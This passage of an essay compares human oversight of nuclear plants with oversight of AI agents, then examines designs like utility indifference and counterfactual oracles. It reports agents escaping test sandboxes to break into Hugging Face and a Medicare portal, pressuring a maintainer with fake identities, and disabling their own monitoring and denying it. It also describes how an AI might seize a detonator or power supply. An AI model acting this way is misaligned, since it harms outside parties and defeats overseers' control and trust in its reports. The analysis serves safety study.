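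A federal rule adopted in June 1984 required reactors like Salem's to have equipment, separate from the scram system, that would automatically stop the turbine and start the backup feedwater pumps. In its answers to Senator Biden, the NRC had explained that if a typical reactor of this type lost all its main feedwater at full power and nobody scrammed it, the pressure would peak at about 3,650 pounds per square inch (psi). Above about 3,200 psi, some important valves might deform. If the turbine stopped within 30 seconds, the peak would be only about 2,700 psi. The operators would no longer have to scram the reactor within the first two minutes.

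Lochbaum argues that the rule came too late to matter much, because the repairs ordered after Browns Ferry and Salem had already made scrams more reliable. Reactors also needed fewer scrams, down from an average of eight a year in 1980 to fewer than two by 1992. The NRC concluded in 2003 that the rule had reduced the risk at a reasonable cost. Whether or not the rule mattered much, needing fewer scrams reduces risk without requiring a new device or a better operator.

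The depot could try any of these approaches. The table starts with a surprised operator who fails half the time. It also uses the 19% figure from Salem's breakers.

| Change at the depot | Overflows for every million demands before the change |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Cut the number of demands to a quarter | 12.5 |
| Train the operator to fail only 10% of the time | 10 |
| Add a second device of the same kind | 9.5 |
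| Add an independent device of a different kind that fails 1% of the time | 0.5 |

On these figures, good training helps about as much as a second identical device, and a different kind of device helps far more than either. The table overstates the benefit of adding devices, though, because it assumes that the operator stays equally capable. If Bainbridge is right, making failures even rarer will leave the operator less prepared for the next one. New devices also introduce new faults. MCAS was an automatic system added to improve the aircraft's handling, and at Browns Ferry other safety devices hindered the crew.

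Training has a different weakness. Landman's pilots clearly improved only at the kind of problem they had practised. Training also has to work on every operator and keep working for years. Even right after their class, most of the Salem staff whose tests the NRC checked could not list every step of a manual scram correctly.

The choice between adding a separate automatic device and training operators should usually depend on the time available. When an accident takes a minute or two, as it could at Salem at full power, even the crew's 25-second response leaves little margin, and the device is the better investment. Training is worth more when operators have longer and designers may not have foreseen the failure. At Browns Ferry, no automatic system would have detected that the pipe needed to drain between scrams, but the crew had 14 minutes and got every rod in.

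## People supervising AI agents when a safeguard fails

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. A coding agent, for example, reads files, writes code and runs commands on its user's computer. Some of those commands could delete data or expose passwords, so developers add safeguards and expect a person to step in when one fails. This person's job resembles the depot operator's, although today's AI safeguards fail far more often than once in 10,000 demands.

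### How carefully people check

The simplest safeguard is a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse a command before the agent runs it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so approving nearly all of them is not careless in itself. But when the agent presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may reject a plan simply because they would have written the program differently, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of vigilance. Still, people seem to think harder about one large decision than about a small one that follows many others.

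According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off approval prompts or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts off. The Decoder reports that, in an earlier study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom without intervening much more often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue. Approval fatigue resembles the cry-wolf effect, since a prompt is an alarm that is nearly always false.

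Anthropic also ran an experiment, through a research vendor, with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may be because people who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and so make up more of the later group.

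The testers were working on someone else's project and had nothing at stake, so developers may well do better with their own code. Anthropic was also arguing for a new product, "auto mode", which would replace most prompts with a classifier that reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

The results also suggest that people would be a weak backup for the classifier. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). The commands the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to spot too, which is the kind of common-cause failure that worries reactor engineers. Adding the testers as a second check would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%. Even that small gain would depend on people with a classifier staying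 as alert as people without one, and research on automation bias suggests they would not.

These reviewers failed more than 80% of the time, and 95% of the time when the classifier had also failed. Analysts assume a failure rate of 10% for process plants.

In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A user who has not reviewed a command for hours then has to judge an agent that keeps attempting actions the classifier flags as unsafe. This is the handover problem that Bainbridge described. Anthropic also advises users to review important changes to live systems themselves, but users of auto mode have had less reason to practise the careful attention this requires.

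### The alert that did not stop a test

An experiment with prompts can show whether people notice a danger, but not how an organisation responds once someone has. The fullest account of such a response is a technical report from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

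| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
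| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different weakness |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI makes the connection, tells Hugging Face and begins to contain the agents |

The on-call staff investigated the June alert and correctly traced the activity to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network. But this was a hacking test, in which suspicious activity is normal, so it was probably easy to see the alert as a harmless side effect. They explained the alert away after identifying its source, much as the operators at Three Mile Island did with the hot pipe.

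The restart on 7 July resembles what happened at Salem, although OpenAI's staff did much more than Salem's reviewers. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness and reported it to the software's maker. But they closed one route out while the agents kept looking for others, and a new route appeared within a day or so. The leaders of the incident response did not yet know about the message board, or how much it mattered that agents were sharing what they learned.

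Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hindsight makes the 27 June decision look worse than it was, since nobody knows how many similar alerts came to nothing. It is a weaker excuse for the restart, because by then staff had found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the service.

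### Twelve weeks to reach Canberra

After the Hugging Face intrusion led OpenAI to review billions of earlier agent runs, the company found a case that nobody had noticed. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what people did next from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

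OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for reporting such problems about a "security vulnerability". Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

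OpenAI had offered to brief the agency's security staff. Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The same article reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a full account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

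The breach did little damage, and OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent saw patients' records or personal information. The people involved had weeks to act, enough expertise and no alarm to startle them, so neither startle nor time pressure can explain the delay. Both organisations treated an unusual event as routine. OpenAI finished its diagnosis before warning anyone, and the agency handled the warning like any other tip-off. They don't seem to have had an agreed way for an AI company to tell a government that its agent has broken in.

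### A test in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, responded much faster to a failure of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times in July 2026 with several companies' models. To measure what the models could do, AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off some of their safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that nine of these 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.

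In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Another member of the public suspected the code was harmful and opened it only on an isolated system.

AISI's staff were slower to notice than the maintainer. The activity began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. Nobody had set up monitoring for the exercise itself. Once the alert came, the team started reviewing the agent's actions within minutes. Without waiting to find out how many runs had gone wrong or why, they ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour, and they also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

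This is the best response among these incidents, and the staff had two advantages. The alert pointed to data leaving the building's systems, which is hard to mistake for ordinary test activity, and within minutes they found the malicious code on a public website. The institute also had little to lose by ending a test. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that a technical barrier would have been more reliable. The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but it is one case, and a maintainer who had accepted malicious code without noticing would not have raised an alarm.

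### When the agent weakens the monitor

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents doing ordinary programming work weakened the system that monitors them for misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the first case to 3 October and the discovery of the second to 6 October.

*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes two cases. In the first, a researcher had told an agent not to post messages in the company's chat system during a search. The agent later took this as a reason to block safety alerts. The monitor kept recording problems, but no one received the alerts, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. In the second, an agent removed the monitor while copying part of another program. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor,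 the agent said it had not.

That user did what an alert operator should, but it didn't help because the answer came from the system the user suspected. A person supervising an agent needs evidence that the agent cannot alter. This kind of failure is also harder to rehearse for than a stuck valve, since the operator may see nothing unusual.

OpenAI's severity scale determined how urgently people responded. Only the highest rating pages the security team at once, and neither case received it. No automatic system stopped either run. OpenAI says it cannot yet satisfactorily explain what the agents did. Like the NRC after Salem, the company is mainly trying to depend less on people noticing a problem. It has given its automatic reviewer specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to shut down automatically any work that lacks an adequate case for how it is monitored.

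### What the plans ask people to do

After a safeguard fails, a plan can require someone to stop the agent, leave it stopped, preserve the evidence, repair the damage or tell others. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, guidance for outside developers building products on its models, covers most of these. When the monitor stops an agent, developers should not automatically retry the blocked work. They should keep the records and show the error to the person responsible for the task, who should compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do and review any changes.

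The ban on automatic retries is sensible, because retrying was the operators' main error with the Therac-25. The review is harder to do, because someone who may have paid little attention for an hour has to reconstruct a long series of actions and judge which were wrong. The monitor runs slightly behind the agent, so the agent may complete a harmful action before it is stopped. OpenAI explains in the same guidance that for some types of request the monitor only raises an alert, so the developer has to decide whether to stop the agent.

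Laws tend to require a way to stop a system and a report after an incident. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Under the Act, they should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

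A stop button is necessary but not enough. More than a quarter of Volvo's test drivers crashed even though they had a brake pedal. Similarly, a reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't speed up discovery itself. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit would have cut the twelve-week delay by about two weeks at most.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, question whether such requirements achieve much. They distinguish control, which acts before or during an operation to prevent a failure, from oversight, which mostly reviews the operation afterwards or sets policy. They argue that real-time human control is often infeasible, and that a person who approves an automated decision may add only the appearance of supervision. They accept that having a person in the loop can work, but want designers to make a substantive argument that it does in their own system.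 The 13.6% result suggests that designers who rely on permission prompts would often be unable to make that argument.

The companies' own safety frameworks come closer to requiring practice. In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI recommended safety drills at least once a year. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised procedures for pausing training and restricting access to a model in an emergency, and exercises to check that the company was ready. To show how people perform in such drills, a company would also need to publish how many staff took part, whether they knew a failure was coming, and how many ordered the stop in time.

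It can also be unclear who may order a stop. A Claude Code user can interrupt the agent at any moment. At OpenAI in June, on-call staff advised that a stop was unnecessary, which suggests that whoever was on duty effectively made the decision, while the leaders who might have overruled them lacked important information. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI said it would review the stop conditions for tests by outside organisations and set clearer processes for notifying people and escalating decisions.

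### Do these plans assume discipline that nobody has practised?

A critic could put the case against such plans in four steps.

1. Safeguards on AI agents sometimes fail, and some plans then rely on a person to notice, stop the agent, keep it stopped and tell others.
2. Most people in that position have never done this, either for real or in a drill.
3. People often fail to carry out a response they have not practised.
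4. So these plans count on a discipline that nobody has shown the people to have.

The first step is largely true of today's plans, though developers are trying to change that. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Such an environment would rely less on its staff.

It is harder to say whether people lack practice. Two companies have promised exercises, and staff at OpenAI have now handled several real incidents. But millions of ordinary users cannot all train in a simulator every year, and a user who approves 97% of prompts is mostly getting practice at approving them.

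Airline crews did much worse when a familiar emergency came unannounced, which is good support for the claim that unpractised people fail. The evidence from people supervising AI agents only partly supports that claim, because it points to trouble at one stage.

| Incident | Time before the organisation running the agent noticed | Time from noticing to the main response |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days from the start of the break-in | 1 day to begin containment and tell the company |
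| Medicare portal | Up to 8 weeks | At least 4 weeks to tell the agency |
| AISI test | About 3 days | Less than an hour to end every run |

In two of the three incidents, people acted quickly once they understood what had happened, and they had no trouble carrying out a stop. The problems came earlier, when nobody was looking or when someone saw a warning and judged it harmless. Three incidents are not many, and organisations that handle a failure badly may be less likely to publish an account of it. But the pattern matches that of the pilots and reactor crews, who could mostly perform an action once they recognised that it was needed. The conclusion should therefore be narrower than the critic's. These plans depend on people recognising an unfamiliar failure, and there is little reason to expect them to do so reliably.

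### Learning from small failures

Defenders of the plans can point out that AI safeguards fail often enough for people to learn from the failures. A depot operator will almost certainly never see the valve fail, but Zorz reports that OpenAI has seen several other cases of agents starting new work with the monitoring off. Each minor case could be used to teach the next shift. Students in Manzey's laboratory study checked an aid more thoroughly after seeing it fail once.

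Being able to learn from frequent harmless failures is an advantage over the nuclear industry of the 1970s, but only if the lessons reach the people who need them. A team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage had not understood what this meant. Frequent harmless failures can also teach people to ignore dangerous ones, as false alarms did on the Washington Metro.

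Drills also cost less in software. An airline needs a simulator and an instructor, but a company can copy an agent's whole environment and replay a failure as often as it likes. AISI replayed its incident to study the model's behaviour. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* describes how OpenAI replayed earlier failures to test new safeguards before giving staff limited access to a model again.

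Those replays tested models and safeguards. Testing people requires something closer to Anthropic's experiment, which could be used as a drill almost unchanged. A developer could occasionally show users a dangerous command that will never run, then immediately tell them whether they caught it, as airports do with luggage screeners. As in visual search, the drill would probably help people catch only the kinds of danger it includes. It would also annoy people, and some would switch the prompts off. For a company's own on-call staff, an unannounced replay of the June alert would be a better exercise, because the skill they needed was deciding whether to stop.

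### Speed and the cost of stopping

The most promising reply is that stopping an agent, like the manual scram at Salem, can be a single act that is safe whether or not the alarm is real. AISI's staff did not need to understand why the agent acted as it did before ending the runs. A plan that only requires someone to end the run and investigate afterwards takes much less discipline to follow than one that begins with a diagnosis.

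Agents work quickly, however. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. At that rate, an agent could take about 160 more actions before a response as fast as AISI's. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher who concluded from the same intrusion that people cannot realistically monitor so much activity without more AI. Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, and may not stop other programs it has started. Stopping it halfway through a change to a live system could itself cause damage.

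In the Hugging Face case, people had a warning two weeks before the break-in, so lack of time was not why they failed. Speed would matter more with an agent that could do serious harm within minutes. Only an automatic stop would be fast enough then, as with a reactor at full power, and a person's job would be to make sure that nobody restarted the agent too soon.

Ending one test run wastes some computing time and delays a result, but pausing a model's development is far more expensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath, in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that the company had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards. So a company can pause development despite the expense, at least after a public embarrassment. Doing so is much harder when a release date is approaching and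 the only reason to stop is a single ambiguous alert that may well be false.

A plan can allow for this by separating the two decisions. Anyone on duty could end a run as soon as an alert came in, without having to justify it, while senior managers decided whether to halt training or withdraw a product. On 27 June that rule would have stopped the hacking test, causing only a delay. Someone would still have had to decide when it was safe to start again, and the people who made that decision on 7 July did not know everything their colleagues had seen.

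## AI designs that depend on what people do after a near-impossible event

The people who restarted OpenAI's test were responding to an actual failure, but in some theoretical designs for safe AI, people's response to a failure affects the AI's everyday actions even if the failure never happens. The AI chooses its actions by predicting what would happen in a world where some very unlikely event has occurred, including what people there would do. If the AI predicts that they would panic or try again, it chooses its actions accordingly.

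These designs are mathematical proposals, and nobody has used one to control a powerful AI. They are intended for an AI far more capable than its operators, because a design that is safe in that case should also be safe in easier ones.

### A detonator that the AI expects to work

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, described the earliest of these designs in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against humanity. A very capable AI would first take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to change the AI's goals so that it would gain nothing by doing this.

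The AI has a utility function u, which gives every possible history of the world a score, and it picks the plan with the highest expected score. A random event X, such as a quantum measurement, decides whether the explosives go off. With a probability p very close to 1, X = 1 and they explode. Otherwise X = 0 and they do not. Armstrong replaces u with a corrected utility v:

v = u if X = 0

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀) if X = 1

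For any given history up to the moment of X, U(E₁) is the average value of u if the explosives go off, and U(E₀) is the average if they fail. The correction takes away the average value of an explosion and puts the average value of a failure in its place. The expected value of v is then

p × [U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)] + (1 − p) × U(E₀) = U(E₀)

The probability p has dropped out of the calculation, so it doesn't affect the AI's decisions before X. The AI chooses the plan that would do best if the detonator were certain to fail, even though it correctly predicts that the detonator will almost certainly work.

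Suppose a successful defection is worth 100 to the AI, destruction is worth 0, and the explosives fail one time in a million. With the original utility, defecting straight away is worth only 0.0001. A longer plan that disables the detonator first, and works 90% of the time, is worth 90, so the AI chooses that plan. With the corrected utility, defecting straight away is worth 100 and the longer plan is still worth 90, so the AI defects without disabling the detonator and is almost certainly destroyed.

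This trick relies on a general rule, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. An AI whose reward is a fixed constant whenever some event happens will act as if that event were impossible, which they call effective disbelief. A gambler who will end up with the same sum whenever a coin lands heads should bet on tails at any odds, because the bet matters only if the coin lands tails. The proof assumes that the AI cannot change the event's probability.

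The AI with the detonator therefore plans for a world in which someone has pressed the button and nothing has exploded. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015) that without careful measures, people in that world would "probably panic and turn off the machine anyway".

Christiano argued that the AI's behaviour is very sensitive to what people do in extremely improbable cases. If the AI predicts that people will cut its power after the explosives fail, it has a reason to secure its power supply before it defects. The correction removes the AI's interest in the explosives but not in the power switch. Cutting the power would be sensible if the explosives failed, but expecting this would make the AI more dangerous in the ordinary case, where the explosives work.

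### A world in which the AI never switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use a rare event to measure how much an AI changes the world. A powerful AI with the goal of making paperclips might seize the Earth's resources to make more of them. Instead of listing everything the AI must not do, they give it the utility

U = u − μR

where u rewards the task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so the AI cannot justify an enormous impact by making enormous numbers of paperclips.

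To work out R, the AI needs a picture of the world without it. The "on" signal travels down a wire through something unpredictable, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares the world in which the signal got through with the world in which the gas blocked it, using millions or billions of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, the penalty is

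R = max |P(w | signal through) − P(w | signal blocked)|

This is the largest difference that the signal makes to the probability of any set of readings w. The formula depends only on what the world would be like if the gas blocked the signal, so it doesn't matter how rarely that happens.

In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein concede that if the signal is blocked, people will probably doubt their estimate of how unlikely the blockage was and "just try turning it on again". They suggest that other methods could deal with both reactions, but leave the details for elsewhere.

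Restarting the AI after a blocked signal could remove almost all of the penalty. Suppose the AI is considering a takeover that would certainly succeed, and it expects a restarted copy of itself to do the same. If people would leave the AI off after a blocked signal, the takeover has a probability of 1 with the signal and 0 without it, so R is 1. If they would restart it 95% of the time, the copy's takeover raises the probability without the signal to 0.95, and R falls to 0.05.

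Panic would also distort the comparison. If a blocked signal would lead to a public inquiry and a fall in share prices, then the supposedly undisturbed world includes both. An AI that did its job without disruption would incur a penalty because neither happened.

Armstrong and Levinstein also want to seal the AI in a box so that people cannot see whether it is active. This would postpone both reactions, since nobody would know that the gas had blocked the signal. But people build an AI to get something from it, and they would start to wonder why nothing came out.

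### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads it

In this field, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Its answers can still influence the world. It might trick its users into giving it more control, or scare away a company's investors by predicting that the company will fail.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a counterfactual oracle, which gains nothing from influencing people through its answers. After the oracle answers, a random event usually lets people read the answer, and the oracle's reward is then zero. Very occasionally, an erasure event instead hides the answer from everyone, and the answer is scored automatically once the truth is known. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls these two cases "read mode" and "reward mode".

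If F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and E is the erasure event, a suitable reward is −(F − o)² after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is

−P(E) × (expected value of (F − o)², given E)

The oracle cannot change P(E), so it does best by setting o equal to the expected value of F given E. It therefore predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it earns a reward only when its answer goes unread.

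Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling, since the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from predictions that were erased instead of published. Its errors fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones, because publication changed the profits.

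An oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if, after an erasure, doctors would try the treatment without the oracle's advice so that the automatic system could score the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting the same question to a second oracle.

### What happens if staff ask again

Take a company that would make a profit of 6 if nobody read a prediction. The intended answer is 6. Now suppose that staff respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle and publishing its answer. The second oracle says 6, and publication raises the profit to

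0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

The first oracle can predict all this. It is rewarded only if an erasure happens, and the profit will then be 7.8, so it predicts 7.8. The staff's plan for an erasure that may never happen therefore changes the answer they read when there is no erasure.

If staff would respond to a second erasure by asking a third oracle, the second oracle would also predict 7.8, and the first would predict 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. The table continues this calculation, ignoring the tiny chance that several answers in a row are erased.

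| Further oracles that staff are prepared to ask | First oracle's answer | Profit after staff publish that answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7.8 |
| One | 7.8 | 8.88 |
| Two | 8.88 | 9.53 |
| Three | 9.53 | 9.92 |
| As many as it takes | 10.5 | 10.5 |

In the last row, the prediction comes true because people read it. The design was supposed to rule out such self-fulfilling prophecies. This one is harmless, and even more accurate than the intended answer. But if the same rule made a bleak forecast come true, staff who kept asking would help cause the failure they feared.

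An oracle could instead assume that all later answers will be erased too, but this makes the imagined world much stranger. If one answer in 1,000 is erased, the chance of five erasures in a row is one in a thousand trillion, and the oracle would have to predict how people would behave when very frustrated by repeated erasures.

Other organisations can cause the same problem. A commenter on the forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that several groups might build oracles to predict the same market. Unless they all erase their answers at the same times, each oracle will learn from episodes in which people have read the other oracles' answers. One company's rule against asking again would not prevent this.

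### Armstrong's remedy

Armstrong feared two reactions to an event that was supposed to be nearly impossible. People might decide that all their models were wrong and start behaving wildly, or they might be embarrassed and retry by switching the AI on again.

Doubting the models would be reasonable. Suppose engineers expect the gas to block one signal in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they built the equipment badly and it blocks one signal in ten. Out of a million signals, bad equipment would then block 100 on average, and the gas would block one. Anyone who saw a blocked signal should be about 99% sure that the equipment was faulty.

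His remedy is to add an earlier stage that fails much more often. The "on" signal first passes through stage Y, which blocks it 1% of the time, and then through stage X, which blocks it with a tiny probability ε. People see only that the signal did not arrive, and cannot tell which stage blocked it. Stage Y accounts for a share of 0.01 of all signals. Stage X accounts for 0.99ε, because it can only block signals that got past Y. So when a signal fails to arrive,

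P(Y blocked it) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99ε) = 1 / (1 + 99ε) ≈ 1 − 100ε

If ε is one in a million, stage Y accounts for about 99.99% of blocked signals. People will assume that stage Y blocked the signal, and they will be wrong only about once in 10,000 blocked signals. The AI still bases its plans on a failure at stage X, but it now predicts that people in that world will think something fairly ordinary has happened. Stage Y also makes bad equipment an unlikely explanation, because stage Y blocks 10,000 signals in a million and bad equipment blocks only 100.

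Armstrong thought people would think seriously about a 1% event beforehand. They might make binding commitments or take out insurance, so that they would not just ignore the result and try again.

Armstrong ruled out the remedy where the rare event is extremely dangerous. For the detonator, an extra stage would make the explosives fail once in a hundred times instead of once in a million. For a low-impact AI or an oracle, a blocked signal or an erased answer wastes only some time and money.

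The remedy also does not fix the AI's own reasoning, because it hides the difference between the stages from people but not from the AI. When the AI imagines a failure at stage X, the most likely explanation may still be bad equipment, or something odder. Christiano warned that conditioning on an extremely unlikely event can lead to strange beliefs, such as that the world is not what it seems, and concluded that the event cannot safely be too rare. *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* makes a similar criticism, that an AI ignoring most of the real probability has "weird beliefs" about how people's intentions relate to their pressing a button.

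### Is one in a hundred enough?

Nobody has tested how people respond to a blocked signal or an erased answer, so the evidence from pilots, plant operators and laboratory volunteers applies only indirectly. That evidence suggests the remedy would work well in some circumstances and hardly at all in others.

How much practice people get depends on how often they use the system as well as on the 1% chance. A team that asked an oracle ten questions a day would lose an answer about every ten days, and would soon get used to it. A team that started a low-impact AI once a month would have an 11% chance of seeing a blocked signal in a year, and would wait about eight years on average to see one. For most of that time its staff would be unpracticed in handling a blocked signal, just as they would have been without the remedy. The low-prevalence effect should matter little in either case, because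 a missing answer is hard to overlook.

Ordinary training improved Landman's pilots and Becker's students mainly at the kind of problem they had practised. Stage Y instead gives the busy team practice with exactly what they would see if stage X failed, so they should be able to apply everything they have learned.

But frequent practice reinforces whatever people do, and nothing would discourage them from asking again. A second attempt gives staff the answer they wanted 99% of the time, and no alarm sounds. The only harm is a slight, invisible change in all the oracle's other answers. At Salem, staff retried by restarting a nuclear reactor, where the dangers were far more obvious. After a year of erasures, the busy team might be firmly in the habit of breaking the rule.

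The remedy also conflicts with a lesson from other industries. After Salem, the NRC required reactor owners to find out why a reactor had shut down before they restarted it. Armstrong's remedy works only if nobody finds out which stage blocked the signal. An engineer who examined the equipment and found that stage X had failed would be back in the situation Armstrong wanted to avoid, and the AI could predict the examination. The designers would have to make the system destroy the evidence automatically, and persuade careful engineers to accept that.

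However, people may not need to be perfectly disciplined. Suppose that after any erasure staff ask another oracle with probability q. The first oracle's answer a then satisfies

a = (1 − q) × 6 + q × (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × a)

If staff break the rule 10% of the time, the answer is about 6.2 instead of 6. At 50% it is about 7.3, and at 100% it is 10.5. Occasional lapses also have little effect on the low-impact penalty, since a 10% chance of a restart would reduce R only from 1 to 0.9. Both designs can still work if staff lapse occasionally, but not if they habitually try again. Lapses would matter more for a question where a small change in the forecast could start a panic.

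This makes the discipline easier to maintain than it first appears, especially if software enforces it. An oracle's operators could lock a question after an erasure so that nobody in the organisation could ask it again, though staff might still reword the question or use another company's oracle. A low-impact AI is a harder case because leaving it off after a blocked signal means giving up a very expensive machine, perhaps for good. Armstrong and Levinstein note that people who had built an AI would certainly want to use it.

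### Making the rare event ordinary

Christiano himself preferred to condition on reasonably likely events rather than extremely unlikely ones. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, from a collection of his essays, applies a similar idea to supervision. Before each action, the AI has a very small chance, say 0.001%, of consulting a person. Otherwise, it does what it predicts the person would have told it to do.

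Christiano considered the danger that someone who stepped in only once a century might have forgotten what to do. But he pointed out that this depends on how often each person is consulted, not on how often each machine refers a decision. If 1,000 machines each made 1,000 decisions a day and referred 0.001% of them to the same supervisor, that person would get ten cases a day. The work would be routine for the supervisor even though very few decisions were referred. The supervisor could also take hours over a case, because the machine would not be waiting for the answer.

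People would also have little reason to panic or retry, because nothing has failed when the AI consults a supervisor, whose job is to answer. This avoids most of the difficulties that the pilots and reactor crews faced. However, it requires an AI that can predict human judgement well, and Christiano accepted that a weak predictor would make mistakes that a real supervisor would catch.

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he compared the scheme with ordinary machine learning, where developers often train a system on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Under his scheme, people label a random selection of the system's real cases, chosen after the system has made its decision. As long as the system cannot predict which cases people will label, it cannot behave well on those and badly on the rest.

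*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* extends this reading to Armstrong's oracle, where an erasure just means that the current question has been chosen for training. On this view, a developer could set the erasure rate by how much training data the oracle needs. If 5% of questions went to training and users saw a message telling them so, they would lose one answer in 20, but no one would think that a near-miracle had occurred.

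This is the most convincing answer to the worry about panic, but the temptation to ask again remains, because a user whose question was used for training still wants an answer. The true result must still come about without influence from any oracle. The post also lists problems unrelated to human discipline. For instance, training might produce a system that pursues a goal other than accuracy on the current question, or a hostile group might one day control the oracle's rewards.

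### Keeping the event inside the AI's model

Another approach is to make sure that the rare event never happens. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that plans using a model of a world in which people always see a blank screen instead of its answer. In the real world, they always see the answer. Since no answer is ever erased, no one has to follow a rule about what to do after an erasure.

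The AI still has to predict what the modelled people would do when they see the blank screen. Holtman concedes that if they would routinely consult a second oracle, the answers become harder to interpret, as in Armstrong's version. His design does not need real people to behave well after an erasure, but its answers still depend on what the modelled people would do.

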